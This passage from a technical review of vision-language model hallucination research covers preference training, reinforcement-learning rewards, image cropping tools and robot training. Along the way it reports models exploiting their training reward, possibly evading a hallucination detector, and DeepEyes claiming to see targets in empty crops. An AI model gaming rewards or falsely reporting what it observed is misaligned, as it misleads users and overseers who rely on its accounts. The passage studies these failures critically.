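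Having the trained models write bounding boxes as they described new images helped slightly, but the models also said less. By the published averages, invented objects in Phi-3's captions for 100 Objects365 images fell from about 26 to 19, while correctly identified objects fell from about 170 to 151. The models still invented things, and because the same model generates both the boxes and the words, the boxes can be just as wrong. In one example, a model described a woman who was not in the painting and supplied a box for her. In another, it drew a box around a rhinoceros and called it an elephant.

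Geigle and colleagues trained small added matrices instead of the full language models and used less data than many developers do. They acknowledge that a benefit might appear at a larger scale. A limited search found no later study that repeated their comparison. The closest is *GAVEL* (2026), in which models must find the error in a caption and mark the relevant part of the image. Some models identified the false phrase but marked an imprecise region, while others drew a plausible box but gave a partly wrong explanation. This fits the earlier finding that locating an object and judging a claim about it are partly separate skills.

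### Preferring the accurate description

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same image. For a photograph of a banana on a plate, the preferred response y⁺ might be "a banana on a plate" and the rejected response y⁻ "a banana and a knife on a plate". The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), maximises the average of

log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | v, x) / p_ref(y⁺ | v, x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | v, x) / p_ref(y⁻ | v, x) ) ] ),

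as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) sets it out. Here v is the image, x is the prompt, p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the strength of the comparison. At the start the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ then gives 0.53, and training continues to widen the gap.

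The self-injection method creates the rejected response in each pair by having the model add hallucinations to a description. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) instead samples several responses from the model and chooses among them with a classifier trained to detect hallucinations.

Every term of the training objective includes the image, but the model can often meet the objective without using the image. If the rejected descriptions tend to be longer or to mention knives, the model can learn to write shorter descriptions or avoid mentioning knives, whatever the picture shows. Pairing the same two descriptions with two different images, so that the description preferred for one image is rejected for the other, would remove this shortcut.

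*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compares four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original model to test how much of their improvement the original could match by ending its captions earlier. The table gives the reduction in CHAIR_i that remained at equal recall, across two sets of MSCOCO images.

| Preference-trained version | Remaining reduction in CHAIR_i |
|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.3 to 5.0 points |
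| CHAIR-DPO | 2.4 to 4.6 points |
| CSR | 1.3 to 2.5 points |
| HA-DPO | None measurable |

Three of the four methods therefore did more than shorten the descriptions. A further experiment restored omitted objects until those three models were within one point of the original's recall. Their error rates, counting each distinct object once, were still 5.2, 1.9 and 1.1 points lower than the original's. This is the best evidence here that training can reduce false identifications in free descriptions, although all four versions start from the same older model.

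Preference training can also weaken other abilities. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that standard DPO reduced hallucination but lowered general performance. Its method adjusts the training for the difficulty of each preference pair. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost less general ability with this method than with standard DPO on most benchmarks, and its hallucination rate in free descriptions was 28.0 percent, compared with 35.7 percent with standard DPO.

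### Giving more weight to words that depend on the image

Training could also give more weight to the few words in a caption that the image helps to predict. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, measured each token's dependence on the image as

d = (p_clear − p_noisy) / max(p_clear, p_noisy),

where p_clear is the token's probability with the clear image and p_noisy is its probability when heavy noise covers the image. If noise lowers the probability of "knife" from 0.6 to 0.3, d is 0.5, and the token is image-positive. If noise raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, d is −0.5, and the token is image-negative. Tokens with d near zero are image-invariant.

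Shen and colleagues tried emphasising image-positive tokens, the obvious choice, and also tried emphasising image-negative tokens. They multiplied each token's loss by a weight proportional to e^(τw), where w is the size of d for tokens of the emphasised kind and zero for all others. With τ at 0.5, an emphasised token counts at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as much as the others. The table shows results for free descriptions.

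| Model | CHAIR_s, ordinary | CHAIR_s, positive emphasised | CHAIR_s, negative emphasised | Recall, ordinary | Recall, positive emphasised | Recall, negative emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 examples | 54.2% | 56.8% | 51.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 examples | 57.0% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.6% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 76.6% |
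| PaliGemma-3B | 51.0% | 52.8% | 47.8% | 76.3% | 79.1% | 74.4% |
| Bunny-8B | 44.4% | 44.0% | 40.4% | 74.4% | 75.9% | 73.5% |

Emphasising image-positive tokens made every model mention more of the objects that were present. CHAIR_s rose in only two of the five cases, although Shen and colleagues conclude that emphasising these tokens also increases hallucination. Emphasising image-negative tokens lowered CHAIR_s in all five cases with little change in caption length, although recall fell in four. CHAIR_i improved by less than one point in four cases and by 3.2 points in the other.

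Most image-negative tokens are not names of objects. Emphasising them reduces the influence of object words, including those that the training captions got wrong, so the improvement doesn't suggest that the model checks the image more carefully. The result also seems to conflict with Lee and Hwang's finding that grounding improved when training used only the examples and words for which the image helped most. The two studies selected and weighted words differently, and no experiment has compared the methods directly.

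A simple control casts doubt on even the modest benefit. When Shen and colleagues discarded a random fifth of the 150,000 examples and trained normally, CHAIR_s fell from 57.0 to 50.4 percent, with recall at 78.3 percent. Emphasising image-negative tokens gave 48.8 percent, only 1.6 points better. They ran each experiment only once, so chance could explain this difference. The method raised accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions from 59.9 to 64.2 percent with this training set, but only from 85.4 to 85.9 percent with a different one.

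### Rewarding answers that change when the image is masked

Reinforcement learning can reward a model's use of the image more directly. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of five responses are right, each right one gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82, whether or not the model used the image.

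When Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained this way, they attributed 67 percent to misreading the image. Their remedy, PAPO, adds three terms to the quantity that training maximises:

γ KL( π(o | q, I) ‖ π(o | q, I_mask) ) − η₁ H[π] − η₂ H[π_mask].

Here π gives the model's probabilities for a response o to question q, I is the image, and I_mask is the same image with about 60 percent of its patches blacked out. The first term rewards the model for giving different probabilities with the full image and the masked one. It resembles the grounding measure G defined at the start, but uses a masked image instead of an unrelated one. The other two terms stabilise training by keeping the model's uncertainty H low with both images.

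The program computes the first term as r − log r − 1, where r is the response's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. The result is zero when r is 1, 0.31 when r is 2 and 0.19 when r is 0.5. PAPO therefore rewards a response whose probability changes when most of the image is hidden, even if the response becomes more probable. *CPPO* (2026) adds that PAPO applies this reward to every token and to wrong answers as well as right ones.

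The accuracies below are averages over nine question sets with short answers that a program can check by exact match. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and the reference penalty keeps a model close to its state before training.

| Model and training method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without reference penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% |
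| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with an uncertainty term | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |

Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5 percent from their training method, PAPO. The largest gain comes from a comparison with a DAPO model whose training had collapsed. The gain is less than one percentage point over a DAPO model with an added uncertainty term. Removing the reference penalty improved the 7B model nearly as much as PAPO did, though PAPO still improved the 3B model by about three points after the penalty was removed. In the main 7B comparison with GRPO, about 60 percent of the total gain came from one counting test, on which accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 percent.

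Perception errors also fell by 30.5 percent with PAPO. In a sample of 60 answers that originally contained perception errors, about 40 percent became correct, 24 percent still had perception errors and 25 percent had errors of another kind. Because the models choose words partly at random in these tests, running the original model again would also have corrected some of its errors. Checking a matching set of originally correct answers would show how many new errors PAPO introduced.

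Giving the masking term too much weight can make a model's output depend on the image without making the model check its claims against it. With γ at 0.04, twice the recommended value, the 3B model's average accuracy collapsed to 34.4 percent. In a collapsed 7B model, the responses drifted into irrelevant words and numbers, and their dependence on the image varied far more from token to token than in a normal model. Wang and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting the reward.

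Better scores after reinforcement learning also don't prove better vision. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models on severely corrupted visual data, and their scores still improved, in some cases matching or exceeding those of models trained on intact data. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not uniformly improve visual perception. A comparison with an ordinary GRPO model is therefore necessary, and PAPO's results include one.

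Later methods apply the reward more selectively. *PRPO* (2026) argues that treating all tokens alike lets ordinary language obscure the visual signal, so it gives more weight to the tokens that depend most reliably on the image. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a separate model to find hallucinated tokens and penalises only those. The rate of detected hallucinations fell and then levelled off, which the paper presents as evidence that the model had not learned to evade the detector. But a model that evades the detector on some kinds of error could produce the same curve, so the claim needs an independent check.

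### Testing visual claims in the middle of reasoning

Long reasoning can undo a correct first reading of the image. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three open reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. Some reasoning improved accuracy on every benchmark, but on two that depend heavily on vision, accuracy fell by more than two percent from its peak with further reasoning.

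Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, and it attributed 55 percent to perception and 33 percent to logic. They counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. The paper gives the recoverable share of perception errors as 32 percent but elsewhere calls it a majority, which would fit if the 32 percent were a share of all errors. The measure is generous, as they acknowledge, because a model stopped at several points has several chances to guess correctly.

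Attention to the image also declined as the models generated text. Showing the image again at intervals raised Vision-R1's average on four benchmarks from 50.4 to 51.7 percent, while inserting phrases such as "I have to look back" raised it to 51.0. The second result fits the image-swap experiments, in which a model's saying it would look again had a limited effect.

The training method that they propose, VAPO, tests the model with specific visual claims. GPT-5 writes equal numbers of true and false claims about each image without seeing the question. During training, the program cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points, inserts a claim at each and asks whether it is true. The perception reward is a weighted share of correct judgements:

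R_perc = Σₖ wₖ sₖ / Σₖ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(β aₖ/T).

Here sₖ is 1 if judgement k is right and 0 if it is wrong, aₖ is the position of the cut, and T is the length of the reasoning. With β at 1.5, a judgement at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is

R = R_acc + R_fmt + 0.1 × R_perc,

where R_acc and R_fmt reward a correct answer and the required format. The last term applies only when the final answer is correct, so that the model can't profit from very short, useless reasoning. A model that accepts every claim earns half the perception reward, because half the claims are false.

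This comes closer than PAPO to training the model to check claims against the image, since a mismatch should change the judgement from "yes" to "no". But GPT-5 supplies the claims, and the reward goes to the reasoning that preceded each judgement. The model doesn't have to identify its own doubtful claims or correct them.

VAPO's 7B model averaged 51.1 percent on six mathematical benchmarks and 63.1 percent on four general ones, compared with 49.1 and 59.9 percent for Vision-R1. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the perception reward, because Vision-R1 was trained differently. A better comparison varied the number of inserted claims, starting from zero, which amounts to ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy over all ten benchmarks rose quickly as claims were added and levelled off near 20 claims.

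More than half of the gain on the general benchmarks came from HallusionBench, where VAPO scored 57.4 percent and Vision-R1 49.5. Another baseline, VLAA-Thinker, scored 54.7. None of the ten benchmarks counts the objects a model invents in a free description, so the study doesn't show whether VAPO reduces this kind of error.

### The confidence of the remaining errors

Geigle et al., Shen et al., Wang et al. and Tian et al. report accuracy or hallucination rates in their main results, but not whether the models stated their remaining errors more or less confidently after training. Training could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

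PAPO gives a specific reason to measure this. Its uncertainty terms push the model towards low uncertainty even when most of the image is hidden, though a well-calibrated model should usually be less certain then. The terms apply to the whole response, so they might have little effect on confidence in the final answer.

VAPO's reward doesn't encourage calibration either, because it counts only whether "yes" or "no" is more probable. A model that accepts a false claim with a probability of 0.51 scores zero, the same as one that accepts it with a probability of 0.99. Replacing sₖ with one minus the squared error used in the Brier score would give the first model 0.74 and the second 0.02. Training would penalise confident misidentifications more than uncertain ones.

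## Whether training through action reduces misidentification

When a model trains on a fixed image, a wrong answer lowers its reward but doesn't change what it sees next. A system that has to choose where to look, or act on what it sees, could also observe the consequences of its mistakes. If a robot mistakes a reflection for a doorway and drives into it, the collision is evidence that it was wrong. Enough such experience might make a model less likely to assert things it hasn't checked.

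### Kittens and active perception

The best-known evidence for this idea is an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other around, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow edge and an apparent drop. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, the active kittens distinguished the shallow edge from the drop, but the passive kittens showed no evidence of doing so. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* adds that the passive kittens placed their paws abnormally when guided by sight.

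Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for developing visual skills. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* describes a weaker interpretation, in which both kittens saw the same things but the passive one had not yet learned to connect what it saw with its own movements. The experiment also didn't test whether the passive kittens mistook one object for another, so it is better evidence about guiding movement by sight than about identifying things.

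The computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy applied a related idea to machines in "Active Perception" (1988). She treated perception as a control problem, in which a system adjusts its sensors according to its current interpretation of the data. One way to choose the adjustment is by expected information gain. Her proposal was about collecting better data, but better data doesn't guarantee that a system will learn to correct false claims.

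### One training loop

A VLM can act on a photograph by requesting an enlarged crop. V*, published in 2024, is a method for this kind of visual search, with a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large images. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, popularised cropping and zooming in the middle of written reasoning, but OpenAI did not disclose how it works. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to do something similar in *DeepEyes*.

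Suppose the question is "what colour is the woman's scarf?" and she is a small figure in a street scene. One round of DeepEyes training works as follows:

1. The model receives the photograph and the question, and writes some reasoning.
2. It either answers or writes the coordinates of a box.
3. If it writes coordinates, a program cuts that box out of the original photograph, and the crop's image tokens join the end of the sequence.
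4. The model continues with both the photograph and the crop available. It can request more crops before it answers.
5. The program scores the whole attempt, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

The reward is

R = R_acc + R_format + R_tool,

where R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format penalises badly structured output. The model gets R_tool only if the answer is correct and it made at least one crop. With invented values of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the bonus, four attempts at the scarf question would score as follows.

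| Attempt | Reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the scarf, answers correctly | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Crops a blank wall, answers correctly | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| Answers correctly without cropping | 1.0 | 0 |
| Crops the scarf, answers wrongly | 0 | −1.63 |

Training encourages cropping the wall as much as cropping the scarf. Zheng and colleagues tried to make cropping worthwhile by filtering the questions before training. They removed questions that the original model always or never answered correctly, and kept questions about fine detail only if the correct region made them solvable.

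DeepEyes reports that accuracy on V* rose from 71.2 to 90.1 percent. Later evaluations of the model found lower scores, between 83 and 86 percent. On POPE, the test of whether an object is present, accuracy rose from 85.9 to 87.7 percent. It rose by 4.6 points when the absent objects were chosen at random but fell by 1.9 points when they were objects that often appear with those in the picture. A greater tendency to answer "yes" could produce this pattern, because it raises accuracy on objects that are present and lowers it most when an absent object is plausible.

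### What a crop can add

A correct crop can help. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2,753 wrong answers from three open models that became right when the models received an enlarged crop of the relevant region. In one condition, the models had first seen the image with one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original. Enlarging the pixels a model had already received, without adding any detail, fixed 47 to 73 percent of these errors. Enlarging a random region in the same way fixed 1 to 3 percent.

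Enlargement works because the encoder divides the region into more patches. Qwen2.5-VL turns a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels into 256 tokens, of which a scarf might occupy nine. An enlarged crop can give the scarf and its immediate surroundings all 256. Supplying a region's stored tokens again fixed only 4 to 19 percent of the errors. Re-encoding a region therefore helps much more than rereading its stored tokens, even when it reveals no new pixels.

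The experimenters chose the regions to crop, so these results show what a well-placed crop makes possible. A model trained to crop also has to find the right region itself and use what the crop shows.

### Replacing the crop

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether DeepEyes and a similar model, Pixel Reasoner, use their crops by replacing them with crops from the wrong part of the image. Accuracy on V* hardly changed. Inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning changed it much more, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the models largely ignore the crops. The comparison is uneven, though, because a false sentence can support a wrong answer, whereas a wrong crop usually just fails to support the right one, and the model still has the whole photograph.

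*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models. The table shows accuracy on V* when a model had no cropping tool, when it received the crops it asked for, and when it received random crops from the same image instead.

| Model | No tool | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
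| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

Neither the cropping tool nor the content of the crops affected DeepEyes's accuracy. Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models, by contrast, often wrote that the crop didn't match their request and requested another, and many attempts ran out of permitted tool calls before producing an answer. A check requires detecting a mismatch and withholding an answer, although the benchmark marks this as a failure. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy was still well below the level with proper crops.

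They also measured the correct option's lead in probability over the most likely wrong option, before and after each crop. For DeepEyes, the requested crop increased this lead by 0.41 on average and an irrelevant crop increased it by 0.36, so most of the increase came from making a request, whatever the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the requested crop increased the lead by 0.20 and an irrelevant crop by almost zero.

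Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify 71 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts as "Calling Without Looking", nearly the same share as for DeepEyes. This label covers attempts in which the model already strongly favoured the right answer before its first crop, so the crop could do little to improve the answer. But a look that confirms a right answer can still be a check if a different result would have changed the answer. The collapse with random crops suggests that many of Qwen3-VL-8B's looks were such checks.

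### Harder searches

How much the crop matters also depends on the task. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about details in crowded scenes. Nearly all of these details cover at most 1 percent of the image. They tested nine models and replaced the crops with black images of the same size.

| Model | V*, black crops | V*, real crops | VisualNeedle, no tool | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops |
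|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 97.4% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 85.3% | 92.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% |

The models answered most V* questions correctly even when every crop was black, because they could often answer from the full image. Nearly all of Gemini's success on VisualNeedle, however, depended on what the crops showed. A model that seems to ignore its crops on V* might therefore use them when the full image isn't enough.

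Making more crops didn't reliably produce better answers. GPT-5.4 made about 11 crops per question and gained 17 points from the tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer than four and gained 40. The majority answer of three people was right 63 percent of the time. Gemini judged the answers that didn't exactly match the reference, including its own, so its lead needs an independent check.

### Seeing the target in an empty crop

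Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's descriptions of its crops are true. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's first crop on V* with one that either contained the target or missed it. They checked whether the model's output described the target as visible in that crop.

| Model | Claims to see an absent target | Denies seeing a visible target |
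|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes can claim to see a scarf in a crop of a wall and still give the scarf's correct colour, because it also has the full photograph. Its claim about the crop is still false, and would mislead a user who treats the crop as proof. CodeV's low rate of false claims isn't good evidence that it looks either, because it denied almost everything. Its training explicitly rewarded cropping the right region, but this evidently didn't teach it to recognise what was there.

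Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model as it learned. Training through action raised its accuracy on V* without the tool from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, but also made its reports of what it saw less truthful. The share of empty crops in which it claimed to see the target rose from 51.7 to 100 percent.

Their explanation is that the model learned to answer more of the questions without zooming, so its reward depended less and less on the crop. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with a cropping tool and matching versions without one. When tested without the tool, the versions trained with it averaged 63.6 and 68.1 percent over six benchmarks, and the versions trained without it averaged 64.4 and 67.8 percent, so practicing on the questions without cropping improved the models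 about as much.

Ma and colleagues also examined 99 questions that one trained model still got wrong after cropping. In 52 cases, it had cropped the wrong place. In 37, it answered wrongly even though a person could see the answer in the crop. In the other ten, the detail was still hard to make out.

### Teaching a model to admit a failed look

FaithTwI, the model that Zhao and colleagues trained, shows that better reports are possible. At each stage of training, they estimated the model's accuracy on a question with and without the correct crop. They kept the question only if

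accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum benefit. They also rewarded the model for answering directly when it could do so reliably, and included questions whose evidence they had blurred or covered. Before this training, the model had studied 1,000 worked examples. In some of them, the first crop missed the target and the model recovered. In others, it searched several regions and concluded that it couldn't answer.

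The next table shows what happened when they left parts out. HaloQuest is a benchmark of hallucination, and higher scores are better.

| Version | Claims to see an absent target | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2% | 70.7% |
| No question selection or reward for direct answers | 7.4% | 62.0% |
| No unanswerable questions | 3.7% | 31.7% |
| No worked examples | 96.3% | 34.2% |

The worked examples reduced false claims far more than the selection of questions, which Zhao and colleagues emphasise. Without the examples, a model trained on questions for which cropping was useful still claimed to see nearly every absent target. It apparently didn't learn from the results of its own crops how to respond when it failed to find a target, and had to be shown. The unanswerable questions contributed most to the HaloQuest score, which fits the earlier finding that models learn to decline when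 training includes cases that call for it.

Cropping improved FaithTwI's accuracy on a benchmark of very large images from 71.5 to 77.3 percent. A version trained without the cropping tool scored 70.6 percent. The false claims were more common with the model's own misplaced crops, at 18.2 percent, than with the substituted ones. The study doesn't report the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on the hallucination benchmarks, so the change after training can't be determined from it.

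### Robots that forget how to answer

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is usually a VLM that developers have trained further to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In most of the available comparisons, models answer visual questions worse after this training, whereas their answers might have improved if acting taught them to identify things more carefully.

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, tested two VLMs on POPE and other visual benchmarks while training them on robot data. Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent. That is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. The result is strong evidence of lost ability but not of more frequent confident errors. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary visual question-answering data didn't prevent a decline.

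*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA-7B, a robot model, with the VLM it was built on. OpenVLA-7B did substantially worse in nearly all areas of visual knowledge, most of all on symbols such as traffic signs and arrows. The study suggests that colour was the exception because it is useful for controlling the robot and common in the robot data. Action training may therefore preserve the distinctions that the actions require and weaken others.

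Other work reviewed in *MAPS* (2025) found that robot training could degrade a model's estimates of depth and draw its attention to irrelevant regions in unfamiliar conditions. Several methods are designed to limit this damage. Yu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original VLM alongside the one trained for robot control. *Actions as Language* (2025) expresses movements in ordinary words, so that robot data more closely resemble the VLM's earlier training data, and reports that the model kept its core abilities in visual question answering. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead merges parameters after robot training. These methods are meant to preserve a VLM's existing abilities, not to improve its vision through action.

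Most VLAs also don't learn from their mistakes as the argument for action requires. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), developers commonly train them to imitate recorded demonstrations. If a person demonstrates how to pick up a banana, training penalises the model for predicting a different movement. The model never reaches for a yellow cloth by mistake and learns from the result. It resembles the passive kitten in the experiment, whose view changed with another kitten's movements.

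### Whether action supplies refutations

The case for action is strongest when a robot does learn from its own attempts. Helmholtz required that an experiment's result not come from the observer's mind alone. The result of a physical action meets that requirement, while a model's written reasoning can't. If a robot identifies a wax banana as a real one and tries to peel it, the attempt will fail however confident the robot was. The robot could also squeeze the banana first, which is a severe test because wax and real bananas feel different.

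But a robot can succeed without perceiving correctly. One that reaches for anything yellow will fetch the banana as long as it is the only yellow thing on the table. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes a related shortcut. A demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so a model can learn to predict the movements from the scene and ignore the instruction. Like the crop of the blank wall, these shortcuts can get a perfect score until the situation changes.

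A failed grasp can also have several causes. The robot may have misidentified the object, misjudged its position or closed its fingers too late. A reward of zero doesn't distinguish these causes, so training may adjust the movement without correcting the misidentification.

For most claims that people ask VLMs about, taking action doesn't quickly reveal an error. Picking up an invoice doesn't reveal that the model misread its date, and nothing a household robot does will correct a wrong diagnosis from a scan. The loss of knowledge about traffic signs suggests that a robot's tasks can fail to test even claims about everyday objects.

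Simulators can easily provide millions of attempts, but they have regularities that the real world may lack. If every simulated mug has a handle and every simulated bowl lacks one, a model can separate mugs from bowls by the handle alone. It would be confident, and usually right in the simulator, but would call a handleless mug a bowl in a real kitchen. More practice in the same simulator would strengthen the error.

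### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these studies isolates the effect of embodied training on confident misidentification. The robot studies change the training data, the form of the output and the model's experience of action at once, and the reported scores don't separate confident errors from hesitant ones.

Experimenters could base a better design on the carousel. They would start with identical copies of one VLM and train each on the same amount of ordinary visual question answering, so that none loses the ability to answer. The active copy would choose its own actions among lookalike objects, such as real and wax fruit, and learn from the results. A passive copy would train on recordings of the active copy's images, actions and results. A third copy would receive the same images with correct labels but no actions. A fourth would train with the results shuffled among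 the attempts, to control for practice with the format.

All four would then name objects in new photographs taken outside the training environment and state their confidence. The experimenters would count wrong names given with at least 90 percent confidence, and record Brier scores, false abstentions and the total number of objects named. They should take the same measurements before training. Half the questions should concern properties that had affected the results of actions, such as whether a fruit was wax, and the other half properties that had not, such as the text on its sticker.

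If choosing actions matters, the active copy should make fewer confident errors than the passive one. If the active and passive copies do equally well but better than the copy with shuffled results, the benefit comes from information about consequences, which developers could supply in recordings. If the copy trained on labels does just as well, correct captions would provide the same benefit at a lower cost than robots. If the improvement is limited to properties that affected the results during training, each kind of claim would need its own consequences in training.
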